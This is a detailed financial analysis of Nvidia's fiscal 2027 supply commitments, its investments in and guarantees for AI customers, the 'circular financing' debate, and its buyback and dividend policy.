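Raw materials accounted for about two thirds of the increase in inventory, while finished goods grew much more slowly than sales. This suggests Nvidia was preparing to produce more, because finished goods would probably build up first if it were having trouble selling its products. But these figures cover only inventory Nvidia owns, so they exclude any unsold chips held by distributors or server makers.

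### How much revenue could the orders support?

The $95 billion due over the rest of fiscal 2027 is about $32 billion a quarter, 55% more than the cost of the products Nvidia sold in the first quarter. At a 75% gross margin, the orders could support about $127 billion of revenue a quarter, or $380 billion over three quarters.

This is a rough calculation. Nvidia may pay for a part in one quarter and sell the finished product in another. Some of the money may go toward reserving capacity or building up stock for the following year. Nvidia could also sell products made from existing inventory and place more orders after April. If memory prices rose, the same money would buy fewer parts.

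The estimate was about 11% too high. Nvidia's revenue for the second and third quarters, plus its forecast for the fourth, comes to $342 billion. The products behind those sales should cost Nvidia about $90 billion, close to the $95 billion of commitments.

That close match was partly luck, because Nvidia kept ordering. By late October, according to Tom's Hardware, it had $69 billion of supplier payments due in the fourth quarter alone. Its forecast implied a product cost of about $37 billion for that quarter. Applying the same method to the $69 billion would give revenue of more than $240 billion, compared with the company's forecast of $130 billion. Much of the other $32 billion or so in payments was presumably for parts that Nvidia would sell in fiscal 2028.

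The method works better over a full year. Nvidia had $203 billion of payments due in fiscal 2028, when it expected revenue to grow about 75%. That implies revenue of about $740 billion and, at the gross margin Nvidia expected, a product cost of about $204 billion. Nvidia had therefore already ordered roughly what its forecast required. The match doesn't independently confirm the forecast, because Nvidia had based the forecast on how much supply it could get.

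### Shortages and the jump to $390 billion

In May, Huang expected supply to limit sales of Vera Rubin throughout the product's life. On Nvidia's August call, Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in fiscal 2028, but Nvidia forecast growth of only about 70% because it expected supply to be a bottleneck until at least the end of that year.

The most serious shortage Kress described was in memory, and she expected prices to rise further in 2027. She attributed it largely to AI data centers, so Nvidia's own growth was helping to raise its costs.

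In November Kress said demand still exceeded supply, and that Nvidia might help suppliers expand by paying them in advance or giving them other financial support. Nvidia announced new partnerships with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Kinsus for substrates and with SPIL for advanced packaging, which suggests it needed more of both.

These descriptions of suppliers come from Nvidia, which has an interest in saying that supply is what limits its growth. The memory shortage is easy to believe, however, because Nvidia accepted prices that cut its gross margin by several points, which it wouldn't have had to do if memory had been plentiful.

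| Quarter | Commitments at the end | Cost of products sold | Commitments as a multiple of quarterly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 FY27 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
| Q2 FY27 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| Q3 FY27 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

The third-quarter cost is estimated from the revenue and gross margin in Nvidia's November release. Between April and October, commitments more than tripled, while the quarterly cost of products rose 43%.

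Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory purchases, as ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) also reported. Some of the increase must come from higher prices, so the quantity of parts on order probably grew less than the dollar amount.

Nvidia was also making commitments much further ahead. In October it had $118 billion in commitments due after fiscal 2028, about as much as its total commitments in April.

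### Ordering too little or too much

When Nvidia's margins are high, it loses more by running short of parts than by ordering too many. If a product sells for $100 and contains $25 of parts, Nvidia loses $75 of gross profit when it lacks the parts, and at most $25 when it has the parts but no buyer. Ordering another set of parts is therefore profitable on average if the chance of selling the product is above 25%. At the 71.5% margin Nvidia expected in the fourth quarter, the chance would have to be above about 29%.

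The real cost of a shortage may be lower, since some customers will wait. It can also be higher, because one missing component can hold up a whole rack or data center, and a customer that gives up may switch to a competitor.

The calculation also treats the orders as independent, but in a downturn many products would go unsold at the same time, and Nvidia might have to cut prices on the rest. Nvidia warns in its 10-Q that it may be unable to reduce its supply commitments as fast as demand falls, or at all.

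The contracts vary in how easily Nvidia can change or cancel them. Some let a supplier buy materials according to criteria that Nvidia sets. Nvidia can sometimes cancel, reschedule or adjust these contracts before it places a firm order, though it may have to pay to do so. Other orders are non-cancellable and non-returnable, and Nvidia has placed some of them earlier than it historically needed to. The company doesn't disclose how much of the $119 billion falls into each group.

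Nvidia has misjudged demand before. Its gaming GPUs were popular for mining Ethereum, a digital currency, until 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that didn't need them. When mining declines, miners can sell their used cards, which compete with Nvidia's new ones. Nvidia says past mismatches between supply and demand have led to price cuts, inventory write-downs and cancellation penalties. It is defending a lawsuit in which shareholders allege that it misled them in 2017 and 2018 about mining demand and its distributors' inventory. In March 2026 a federal court allowed the case to proceed as a class action.

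Nvidia can lose money on orders before the goods arrive. In the quarter of the H20 ban, it set aside $5.3 billion for excess supply, including $3.0 billion for purchases it was still obliged to make. Export controls caused most of that loss, but a drop in demand would cause losses in the same way. At the end of April 2026, Nvidia still had a $3.1 billion liability for orders it didn't expect to need.

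Nvidia could also end up with surplus parts even if demand stays strong. It now aims to introduce new data center products every year, and customers may postpone purchases while they wait for the next generation. They may also have nowhere to install the equipment. Huang said in August that sites and power often have to be secured two or three years ahead, so a delay to one building could leave Nvidia or its customers with racks they can't use.

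### Do large orders mean firm demand?

Kress said in August that the commitments gave Nvidia "the confidence in terms of our growth and revenue" because it had already lined up so much of the supply it would need. The company had also received purchase orders for Vera Rubin from every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and server maker. Nvidia knows its customers' plans better than outsiders do, and ordering this much without evidence that they wanted the products would be reckless.

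Nvidia's customers haven't necessarily committed to buy from it as firmly as it has committed to buy from its suppliers. At the end of April, Nvidia had promised to pay suppliers $119 billion, while its deferred revenue included only $297 million of customer advances. Customers had therefore put down very little money that Nvidia could keep if they changed their plans. This doesn't mean that demand was weak, since purchase orders usually don't require payment in advance.

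Nvidia warns that customers may cancel or defer orders, and that announcements of planned purchases are often non-binding. Forecasts can also be too high during a shortage, because customers who expect to receive only part of what they ask for have a reason to ask for more than they need. Because missing a sale costs Nvidia much more than holding surplus parts, ordering heavily would make sense even if the company seriously doubted some of the demand.

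GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* is more cautious than Kress. It says Nvidia's financial commitments secure capacity and customers but also increase its exposure to financing problems and to partners that fail to meet their obligations. That assessment covers Nvidia's support for data center projects as well as its orders for parts.

In April, Nvidia could have absorbed a fairly large purchasing mistake. If it had been unable to use or cancel a fifth of the $95 billion in commitments due that fiscal year, it would have lost $19 billion, about a third of one quarter's operating income. By October, a fifth of all its commitments was $78 billion, slightly more than a full quarter's operating income, even though quarterly profit had grown by 45%.

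If quarterly revenue fell back to $81.6 billion during fiscal 2028, Nvidia would still owe suppliers an average of about $51 billion a quarter. It could pay them and cover operating expenses at the level of late 2026, with over $20 billion left before tax, as long as its customers paid on time. But the products that brought in $81.6 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 cost only $20.5 billion to make. Even if costs rose somewhat by then, Nvidia would be paying for well over $20 billion of parts every quarter that it had no immediate use for.

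## Did Nvidia's investments in AI companies help pay for its own sales?

Some of the money Nvidia invested probably came back as orders. In the first quarter of fiscal 2027 it put $18.6 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, and some of those companies rent computing from cloud providers that buy Nvidia's chips. Even if every dollar had come back, it would have covered less than a quarter of the $81.6 billion in revenue. Nvidia also supported customers by renting capacity from them and guaranteeing their leases. The guarantees were small in April but grew much larger over the summer.

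### What Nvidia bought

Nvidia held $42.3 billion of investments in private companies at the end of April, up from $22.3 billion in January, according to its 10-Q. New investments added $17.9 billion and higher valuations added $2.6 billion, less some small deductions. In the same quarter a year earlier, Nvidia had invested only $0.6 billion in private companies. Nvidia also had $1.0 billion in infrastructure funds at the end of April, and could lose up to $2.3 billion on them, including money it had promised but not yet invested.

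Nvidia also spent about $8 billion on listed shares. The cash flow statement combines purchases of listed shares and bonds, but Nvidia's bond holdings fell by almost exactly the amount that matured or that it sold, so nearly all of the $8 billion must have gone into shares. In total, Nvidia spent about $26.6 billion on stakes in other companies, more than half of its free cash flow of $48.6 billion (cash from operations minus spending on property, equipment and intangible assets). Its stakes grew from $40 billion to $82 billion in three months, partly because share prices rose.

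Nvidia had committed to invest another $27 billion, subject to conditions, and expected to do so by the end of January 2027, an average of $9 billion a quarter.

Nvidia doesn't name the companies in its filing. It discloses only that they include AI model makers that "may indirectly purchase or use our products in the cloud". It had separately announced investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, and it owned shares in CoreWeave, an AI cloud provider. Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, put Nvidia's publicized investments in leading AI laboratories at nearly $50 billion by August. That total may include money Nvidia had promised but not yet paid, so it can't be treated as a share of the holdings on the balance sheet.

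In November 2025, Nvidia (2025) listed a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI and said Anthropic would start with 1 gigawatt. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### Rented capacity, guarantees and leases

Nvidia's cloud rentals return money to its customers more directly than its investments do. A cloud company buys GPUs from Nvidia, and Nvidia pays to use some of them. Nvidia's commitments to rent cloud capacity rose from $12.6 billion to $26.0 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha, and reached $30 billion by April 2026.

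The cloud computing rent Nvidia owed over the rest of the fiscal year averaged $2 billion a quarter, about 2.5% of its quarterly revenue. Part of that rent covers buildings, electricity and the cloud company's profit. Nvidia also needs computing for its own research, so it would have to rent some of this capacity even if it didn't want to help its customers. A long rental contract with Nvidia can still help a small cloud company borrow, because lenders can count on Nvidia to pay.

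The lease guarantees help such companies get buildings. In fiscal 2026 Nvidia agreed to cover some partners' rent if they defaulted, and in return it received warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a set price. Nvidia could owe at most $3.5 billion, and that limit falls as the partners pay their landlords over five to seven years. The partners had put $712 million in escrow, which would reduce Nvidia's maximum loss to about $2.8 billion.

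Nvidia had also signed $32.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet, mostly for data centers for its own research, with terms of 3 to 20 years. It owed another $5.6 billion on leases already running. The rent goes to landlords, and Nvidia can't record a sale when it installs its own chips in a building it leases.

| Link at the end of April 2026 | Amount | Did Nvidia pay it in Q1 FY27? | How it could support sales |
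|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies and infrastructure funds | $18.6 billion | Yes | AI developers can rent more computing |
| Listed shares | About $8 billion | Yes | Companies get money only if they sell new shares |
| Further investment commitments | $27 billion | No | Same as above, but later |
| Cloud rentals | $30 billion | No, these are future payments | Cloud companies gain a reliable tenant |
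| Lease guarantees | Up to $3.5 billion | No | AI clouds can get buildings more easily |
| Leases not yet begun | $32.4 billion | No | Little direct effect |

### From Nvidia to Anthropic and back

Anthropic is an example of how an investment can return as revenue. Nvidia buys new shares in the company, which combines the money with funds from other investors and its own customers and spends it on salaries, computing and other expenses. Not all of the computing runs on Nvidia's chips, and almost none did until shortly before May 2026.

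Anthropic then rents capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave. On the May call, Nvidia's Kress also named SpaceXAI as a supplier. To serve Anthropic, a cloud company orders more racks, often through a server maker. Nvidia can record the sale soon after delivery, but Anthropic pays its rent over several years, so the cloud company has to pay for most of the equipment with its own cash or borrowed money.

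Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends 60% of it on cloud computing. If half of that spending eventually pays for Nvidia's equipment, Nvidia receives $3 billion in revenue. At a 75% gross margin, it earns $2.25 billion of gross profit, and it still owns the shares. This example uses invented numbers to illustrate why a dollar of investment normally pays for much less than a dollar of sales.

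An investment can also lead to more sales than it pays for. Suppose Nvidia's $10 billion persuades a cloud company that the developer can afford a five-year, $30 billion contract. The cloud company might order $15 billion of Nvidia's equipment at once. The cloud company and its lenders would provide most of the cash, but it might never have placed the order without Nvidia's investment.

Nvidia's investment totals set an upper limit on how much of its revenue it paid for with its own cash, but the amount that depended on its support could be higher.

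Nvidia accounts for its investment in a customer and its chip sales to that customer separately. The investment is an asset, so it doesn't reduce profit when Nvidia makes it, and the chip sales count as ordinary revenue. If Nvidia had cut its prices by the same amount instead, revenue and gross margin would both have been lower. US accounting rules generally require a company to subtract payments to its customers from revenue unless it gets something of comparable value in return. Shares bought at a fair price meet that test, but outsiders can't easily judge whether the price is fair when the customer is private and Nvidia is one of its main investors.

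### How much of the $81.6 billion could it explain?

The $18.6 billion was 23% of the quarter's revenue. Including listed shares raises the figure to 33%, but that overstates how much money reached customers, because a company receives no money when an investor buys its existing shares on a stock exchange.

Timing reduces the share further. Developers usually spend new capital over months or years, and clouds order equipment well before it arrives, so much of the money Nvidia invested between February and April could have affected only later sales. It makes more sense to compare all the investments with revenue over a longer period. Nvidia had paid about $37 billion for the private holdings it had at the end of April, and its revenue over the previous five quarters was $298 billion. If all $37 billion had come back as orders during that time, it would have accounted for about an eighth of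 sales.

Nvidia's business was also very large before it invested much. It held only $3.4 billion of private investments in January 2025, and its revenue in the following quarter was $44.1 billion. Growth since then is harder to separate from the investments. Revenue in Q1 FY27 rose by $13.5 billion from the previous quarter, less than Nvidia invested in private companies. Based on the totals alone, its money could have paid for much of that increase, but the delay between investment and order makes this unlikely.

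Many customers didn't need Nvidia's help to pay for its products. Hyperscalers accounted for $37.9 billion of the quarter's revenue in the May figures. Even before 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together generated more than $400 billion a year in cash from operations, or over $100 billion a quarter. That cash also had to cover other expenses, and their spending was rising fast. Kress cited forecasts that hyperscale capital spending would exceed $1 trillion in 2027, so these companies may have to borrow more, but they can do so on their own credit.

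Cloud companies' demand for Nvidia's equipment depends partly on AI developers' funding, because some of the equipment is for those developers. If Microsoft orders racks to serve Anthropic, Microsoft has the cash to pay for them, but its reason for ordering depends partly on Anthropic's ability to raise money. Nvidia estimates that one AI research company contributed a meaningful amount of revenue through cloud rentals, which also suggests this dependence.

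AI clouds and model developers are in a weaker position. In its August 10-Q, Nvidia said both groups lacked the ability to secure long-term infrastructure contracts and investment-grade financing. Its support could therefore make a real difference to whether they got data centers. Nvidia doesn't disclose how much of its revenue came from customers it had invested in or guaranteed, a figure that would settle most of the argument.

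Chips were in short supply in the spring of 2026, so Nvidia could probably have earned much of the quarter's revenue from other buyers. To that extent, investing in Anthropic changed who got the racks more than it changed total sales. That wouldn't be true in a downturn, when there would be fewer other buyers.

### The comparison with Lucent and Nortel

Gerut describes critics' worry that Nvidia's deals make AI companies dangerously dependent on one another. Nvidia invests in a developer, the developer's spending raises Nvidia's sales, and the higher sales give investors a reason to value both companies more highly. Each step can look like independent evidence of demand, even though the same money is behind several of them.

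They often compare this with the telecommunications boom around 2000. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to young phone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. These sales made the equipment makers appear to be growing quickly. When investors stopped funding the young companies, many failed, leaving the equipment makers with bad loans and lost orders. Winstar, a wireless internet company that Lucent had financed, went bankrupt in 2001.

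In Q1 FY27, Nvidia mostly bought shares in AI companies, which don't have to repay shareholders by a set date as they would a lender. A fall in a struggling customer's share price can't directly force it into bankruptcy, as a missed loan payment can. But shareholders are paid last if a company fails, so Nvidia could recover less than a lender would.

Nvidia could also afford large losses. If all its private holdings had become worthless at the end of April, it would have lost $42.3 billion, less than its free cash flow for that quarter. It had $50.3 billion in cash and bonds, and $8.5 billion of debt.

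The comparison is more convincing as a warning about future sales. A slump in AI would reduce Nvidia's orders and the value of its investments at the same time, and the developers and AI clouds would find it harder to raise money from anyone else.

### Nvidia's reply

On the August call, Kress acknowledged that "some will call this circular financing" but said, "We see it differently." She argued that the leading laboratories had good technology and rapidly growing use but were held back by a lack of computing power. In her view, Nvidia's money removes that limit, and Nvidia benefits from the extra sales and from owning part of companies she expects to become the largest in the technology industry.

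She also said the laboratories would account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year. Nvidia's forecast then implied revenue of around $700 billion, which would make their share about $175 billion. Nvidia's publicized investments in the laboratories, made over more than one year, totaled less than a third of that. Most of the money for the equipment would have to come from cloud companies, lenders, other investors or the laboratories' own customers.

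This supports Kress on the narrow question of whether Nvidia was buying its own products. It also means that a quarter of Nvidia's expected business depended on companies that still needed large amounts of outside capital. Kress responded that Nvidia's systems are "fungible and durable", so other customers could use them if a laboratory changed its plans. They probably could during a shortage, but if several laboratories cut back together, rents would fall and the systems would be worth less to whoever took them over.

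Nvidia may also have invested for reasons other than immediate sales. Large AI developers can use chips from Google or Amazon, and owning shares in these developers could help Nvidia keep up with their plans. In Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*, Daniel Newman of the Futurum Group makes a related argument that Nvidia supports AI clouds because it wants large cloud companies that won't design their own chips.

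### Paying AI clouds for unused capacity

In the second quarter, Nvidia introduced an arrangement that ties its support much more directly to its sales. An AI cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent some of the capacity, typically for six years. The cloud company can take that capacity back whenever another customer offers a better price. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as others use the capacity, and Nvidia may receive part of the rental income. These agreements totaled $36 billion at the end of July, with no payments due before fiscal 2028.

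Suppose Nvidia promises to pay a cloud provider $100 million a year to rent a block of GPUs. If another customer offers $120 million, the provider takes that offer and Nvidia pays nothing. If the best other offer is $60 million, the provider rents the GPUs to Nvidia for $100 million. Nvidia can use them for research, but it pays $40 million more than anyone else would. It therefore has to pay when demand for computing is weak, which is also when it is likely to be selling fewer chips.

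"We're not making loans," Kress said, pointing out that independent lenders still judge each deal on its merits. They do, but they know Nvidia has promised a minimum income. She said Nvidia gets paid twice, once for the hardware and again through its share of the rent. In a weak market, Nvidia could instead end up paying for the use of hardware it had already sold.

The promised payments were still modest for Nvidia. At most $6 billion was due in fiscal 2028, less than 1% of the revenue it expected for that year. Nvidia didn't disclose how much equipment the cloud companies bought because of the agreements, so the effect on sales could be considerably larger than the agreements' cost.

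### The $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI

Nvidia took on a much larger risk in August 2026, when it guaranteed part of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a data center campus in Ohio. SB Energy is developing the campus, which will have nine buildings with a total capacity of about 4.25 gigawatts. OpenAI will lease the buildings for 20 years, and with limited exceptions they will contain only Nvidia's AI systems.

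Nvidia's exposure is capped at $105 billion, 30 times the guarantees it had in April. Each guarantee starts when its building is ready, and Nvidia expects the first to start in fiscal 2029. The amount at risk rises as more buildings open and falls as OpenAI pays its rent. The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia also has the option to support another 3.8 gigawatts.

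The guarantee covers the site and its power supply, so OpenAI or its partners will still have to pay for the chips. Nvidia isn't literally paying for its own sales, but the campus might be much harder to finance without Nvidia's backing, and the exclusivity terms keep most rival AI systems out.

Investors reacted badly in July, when reports of the talks suggested a guarantee of up to $250 billion. Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial wrote that the yearly price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default over five years rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured. He estimated that Nvidia's market value fell by $250 billion. The final cap was $105 billion, but he thought investors saw the smaller figure as a sign of less demand rather than less risk.

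By the end of July, Nvidia had also committed to $20 billion of roughly 15-year data center leases that it expected to pass on to third parties. If it can't find anyone to take them over, it will have to pay the rent itself.

### Customer financing by the autumn

| | Apr 26, 2026 | Jul 26, 2026 | Oct 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholdings, excluding listed shares held as long-term assets | $74 billion | $94 billion | $110 billion |
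| Cloud rentals and leases not yet begun | $62 billion | $74 billion | $102 billion |
| Agreements to rent unused capacity from AI clouds | None disclosed | $36 billion | $32 billion |
| Maximum exposure under guarantees | $3.5 billion | $108.5 billion, including Ohio | $118 billion |

The October shareholding figures come from Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). They leave out any listed shares that Nvidia classed as long-term assets, so the April figure is lower than the $82 billion total. The July guarantee figure includes the Ohio deal, which Nvidia signed after the quarter ended but before it published the results.

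Nvidia's guarantees, excluding the one for Ohio, grew from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion between July and October. Nvidia hadn't had to pay anything on its guarantees by November, according to ABC Color. That is mildly reassuring, but the largest one hadn't taken effect, and AI companies could raise money easily throughout the period.

Tom's Hardware counts $540 billion of commitments by combining Nvidia's supply orders, guarantees and AI cloud agreements. That total makes customer financing look bigger than it is, because $390 billion of it is for parts and manufacturing. The guarantees will cost Nvidia money only if its partners default.

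Nvidia was also trying to get others to provide more of the money. In August it signed preliminary agreements with large investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and KKR, aimed at raising more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The firms would decide which projects to fund. Nvidia might cover part of the loss if the equipment was worth less than expected at the end of a deal, so it could keep some of the risk even where outside investors supplied all the cash.

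In November Kress said Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in supporting AI clouds and was rigorously examining future investments and guarantees. Investors had feared that Huang's departure would reduce that support. After she spoke, shares in the AI clouds Nebius and IREN rose more than 10% in overnight trading, and CoreWeave gained 9%. Nvidia's strong results, published the same day, also helped, but the size of the gains suggests investors thought these companies still depended heavily on Nvidia's backing.

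## What did the $80 billion buyback and the higher dividend change for shareholders?

Nvidia spent more than half of its first-quarter free cash flow on stakes in other companies. Most of the rest, about $20.0 billion, went to its own shareholders. After the May announcements, someone with 100 shares, worth about $22,000 at the time, could expect $100 a year in dividends instead of $4. The larger buyback authorization paid that person nothing right away, but it let Nvidia keep buying its own shares. Those purchases had reduced the total number of shares by about 0.3% in the first quarter.

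### How a buyback works

In a buyback, a company purchases its own shares, usually on the stock exchange at the market price, and takes them out of circulation. If a company worth $1,000 has 100 shares at $10 each and spends $100 to buy back ten of them, the company is then worth $900, and the remaining 90 shares are still worth $10 each. The shareholders who sold have cash, and those who kept their shares own a larger percentage of a company that is worth slightly less.

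Earnings per share do rise. If the company earns $45 a year both before and after the buyback, earnings per share go from 45 cents to 50 cents. Associated Press' *Nvidia's board increases chipmaker's share buyback plan by $150 billion* (2026) gives this effect as one reason for buybacks, along with supporting the share price and signaling confidence. In practice the increase is less than 5 cents, because the company no longer earns interest on the $100.

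Nvidia's board approved the additional $80 billion on May 18, with no expiry date. The company still had $38.5 billion left from earlier approvals at the end of April, so it could buy up to $118.5 billion of shares. International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils Record $150 Billion Stock Buyback, Lifting Total to $235 Billion* explains that this is a ceiling, not a commitment. Nvidia can buy on the exchange, negotiate privately with large holders or wait, and it can suspend the program at any time. At the first quarter's pace, $118.5 billion would last almost six quarters.

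### 108 million shares bought, 83 million fewer in total

Nvidia repurchased 108 million shares in the quarter for $20.2 billion, or about $187 each. The monthly average prices were slightly lower, between $183 and $186, because they exclude a 1% federal tax on buybacks. Nvidia bought 84% of the shares in the last five weeks of the quarter, at almost the same prices as in February and March, so it doesn't seem to have been waiting for the price to fall.

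| | Shares |
|---|---|
| Outstanding on January 25, 2026 | 24,304 million |
| Issued, almost all to staff | +37 million |
| Held back to cover staff taxes | −12 million |
| Repurchased | −108 million |
| Outstanding on April 26, 2026 | 24,221 million |

Many companies buy back shares mainly to offset the ones they give employees, according to The Motley Fool's *Nvidia just announced a record $60 billion buyback* (2025). Part of Nvidia's program did the same. Employees received a net 25 million shares, so nearly a quarter of the repurchases, worth about $4.6 billion, only kept the share count from rising.

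Nvidia also spent $2.1 billion on taxes employees owed when they received stock. It withheld some of their shares and paid the tax in cash. This limits the share count much as a buyback does, but Nvidia doesn't include it in the $20.0 billion it says it returned to shareholders.

The remaining reduction of 83 million shares, 0.3% of the total, added less than a cent to adjusted earnings of $1.87 a share. Over the year, the diluted share count fell 0.9% and adjusted earnings per share grew 140%, nearly all of it from higher profit.

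Even the full $118.5 billion would have a modest effect on a company this large. At the share price on the day after the results, it would buy about 540 million shares, or 2.2% of the total. If Nvidia took six quarters to spend it and kept issuing a net 25 million shares a quarter to staff, the share count would fall by about 1.6%.

### Twenty-five times the dividend

A dividend gives every shareholder the same amount of cash per share, whether or not they want to sell. Nvidia had been paying 1 cent a share each quarter, which cost it $243 million. At the new rate of 25 cents, the first payment on its 24.2 billion outstanding shares cost $6.05 billion.

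Nvidia made that payment on June 26 to shareholders of record on June 4. It paid another 25 cents a share on October 1 and scheduled the next payment for December 23, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia posts 103% revenue growth in Q3, reports $115.8 billion earnings* (2026).

Investors usually judge a dividend by its yield, the yearly payment as a percentage of the share price. King (2026) reported in *Nvidia tells skeptical investors that AI is ready to go mainstream* that the shares closed at $219.51 on May 21, down 1.8% despite the larger payouts. At that price, the new dividend of $1 a year yields 0.46%, compared with about 0.02% for the old one.

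A larger dividend may attract funds that invest for income. Some choose companies by yield, but Nvidia's 0.46% is still too low for most of them, since the company's own cash and bonds were earning about 4%. Others weight companies by the total amount they pay out, and Nvidia's total had risen from about $1 billion a year to $24 billion. Funds that look for steadily rising dividends would want to see further increases first. Kress told analysts that Nvidia would review the dividend regularly as the business grew.

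The dividend is also harder to reverse than the buyback. Nvidia's board has to approve each payment and could stop at any time, but investors tend to read a dividend cut as a sign of trouble, while they may hardly notice a quarter with fewer repurchases. The new dividend costs about 13% of the first quarter's adjusted net income, so profit could fall a long way before Nvidia had to choose between paying it and funding something else it needed.

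### Where the $48.6 billion came from

Free cash flow differs from net income because some profit never arrives as cash, and because companies record many sales and costs before any money changes hands. The cash flow statement that Nvidia published in May leads from one to the other:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net income | $58,321 million |
| Remove gains on shareholdings | −$15,936 million |
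| Add back stock-based pay, depreciation, deferred tax and other items | +$4,415 million |
| Increase in unpaid customer bills, inventory and prepayments | −$7,646 million |
| Increase in what Nvidia owed suppliers, tax authorities and others | +$11,190 million |
| Cash from operations | $50,344 million |
| Property, equipment and intangible assets | −$1,790 million |
| Free cash flow | $48,554 million |

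Nvidia's unpaid bills grew by $3.5 billion more than the cash tied up in customers' unpaid bills, inventory and prepayments did. That helped free cash flow exceed adjusted net income by $3 billion, even though Nvidia was growing fast, which normally uses up cash.

Tax explains much of this. Nvidia made no federal income tax payments in the first quarter and had two due in the second. Its first-quarter income tax expense was $11.6 billion, of which it could defer $1.6 billion to later years. If it had paid the remaining roughly $10 billion that quarter, free cash flow would have been about $39 billion. That is a rough lower limit, because the $10 billion includes state and foreign taxes that Nvidia may already have paid.

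Free cash flow had also looked unusually high in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, at $26.1 billion, before falling to $13.5 billion in the second. In fiscal 2027 it fell from $48.6 billion to $21.3 billion over the same two quarters, though this time a $22.3 billion increase in customers' unpaid bills reduced it more than tax did. The average for the two fiscal 2027 quarters, about $35 billion, is a better guide to how much cash the business was producing each quarter.

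### Half of free cash flow

Kress said on the May call that Nvidia planned to return roughly 50% of the year's free cash flow to shareholders. The $20.0 billion it returned in the first quarter was 41% of that quarter's free cash flow. The share would have been about half if Nvidia had paid a full quarter's tax, which would have left $39 billion.

Later on May 20, taekim (2026) asked in *An Interview with NVIDIA CFO Colette Kress* whether the 50% was the permanent plan, and Kress said it was. At an analyst meeting in Taipei on June 2, management raised the commitment to "50% or more" for that year, the next and beyond, according to Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) GTC Taipei Financial Analyst Q&A summary* (2026).

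It is less clear what the 50% applies to. In the interview, Kress answered a question that described it as half of what remained after prepayments to suppliers and strategic investments. On the call, she had said half of free cash flow, which is calculated after prepayments but before investments in other companies. The difference is large because Nvidia spent $26.6 billion on stakes in the first quarter. That left $22 billion of free cash flow, and shareholders received about 90% of it.

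| | Free cash flow | Returned to shareholders | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $96.6 billion | $41.1 billion | 43% |
| Q1 FY27 | $48.6 billion | $20.0 billion | 41% |
| Q2 FY27 | $21.3 billion | $26.0 billion | 122% |
| Q3 FY27 | $43.8 billion | $28.1 billion | 64% |
| First nine months of FY27 | $113.7 billion | $74.1 billion | 65% |

The free cash flow figures for the third quarters of both years come from Quartr's *NVIDIA Q3 2027 earnings summary* (2026). By October, Nvidia had returned well over 50% of its free cash flow to shareholders on the simpler definition. If it returned another $28 billion in the fourth quarter, it would need about $90 billion of free cash flow that quarter to bring the year's share down to half, which is more than the operating income its own forecast implied.

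Kress also told taekim that $1 trillion returned to shareholders was "on the horizon". That would take nearly nine years at the third quarter's rate, or less if cash flow keeps growing quickly.

### Should Nvidia have kept the money?

McCarthy and Huang report in *Nvidia adds another $150 bn to massive stock buyback* that critics say buybacks do little for the share price and take money from hiring, construction or research. The complaint about research and construction doesn't fit Nvidia very well. Free cash flow is what remains after research spending, which had grown 58% in a year. Construction takes little of Nvidia's cash because its suppliers own the factories.

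Nvidia's realistic alternatives to the buyback and higher dividend were to buy more stakes in AI companies, pay suppliers to expand or hold more cash. In the plan Kress presented in May, Nvidia put research and strategic investment ahead of shareholder returns, and its first-quarter spending matched those priorities.

A slump that hurt Nvidia's chip sales would probably also lower the share prices of AI companies, which is a good reason not to put everything into them. Shareholders who receive cash can spread it over other industries or buy shares in AI developers themselves. Regular payouts also make it harder for managers to spend money on weak projects simply because they have it.

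The case for spending the money on suppliers is stronger. Nvidia couldn't get enough parts to meet demand, and $20 billion was about a sixth of everything it had agreed to buy from suppliers. Money spent early on a supplier's new production line might have brought in more profit than a 0.3% reduction in the share count. But a factory takes time to build and equip, so extra cash in April would not have eased that year's shortages much. Nvidia could also still sign large supply agreements while it bought back shares.

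Holding more cash would have protected Nvidia against a downturn, when it would still owe its suppliers. It had $50.3 billion in cash and bonds at the end of April, and it could stop repurchases immediately if sales fell. But money it had already spent on shares would be harder to recover, because it would have to sell new shares when investors were least willing to buy them.

This argument became stronger in the second quarter. Nvidia returned $4.7 billion more to shareholders than it generated in free cash flow, so it could no longer describe that quarter's payouts as money left over from the business. It also kept buying stakes in other companies and raised $24.9 billion by issuing debt. Nvidia was in no danger, because its cash and bonds grew to $56.6 billion.

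Jacob Bourne of Emarketer thinks Nvidia generates enough cash to invest heavily and reward shareholders at the same time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia boosts share buyback by record US$150B as AI boom fuels growth* (2026). But if investing includes buying stakes in other companies, Nvidia had to borrow to do both over the first nine months of the fiscal year.

### Was the price too high?

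Whether a buyback helps the remaining shareholders depends mostly on the price. In the earlier example, the company paid $10 for shares that were worth $10, and nobody gained or lost. Suppose the shares were worth only $8. The company would be worth $800 before the buyback and $700 afterward, or $7.78 for each of the 90 remaining shares. The shareholders who sold would have gained at the expense of those who stayed. If the shares were worth $12 instead, the remaining ones would be worth $12.22 afterward.

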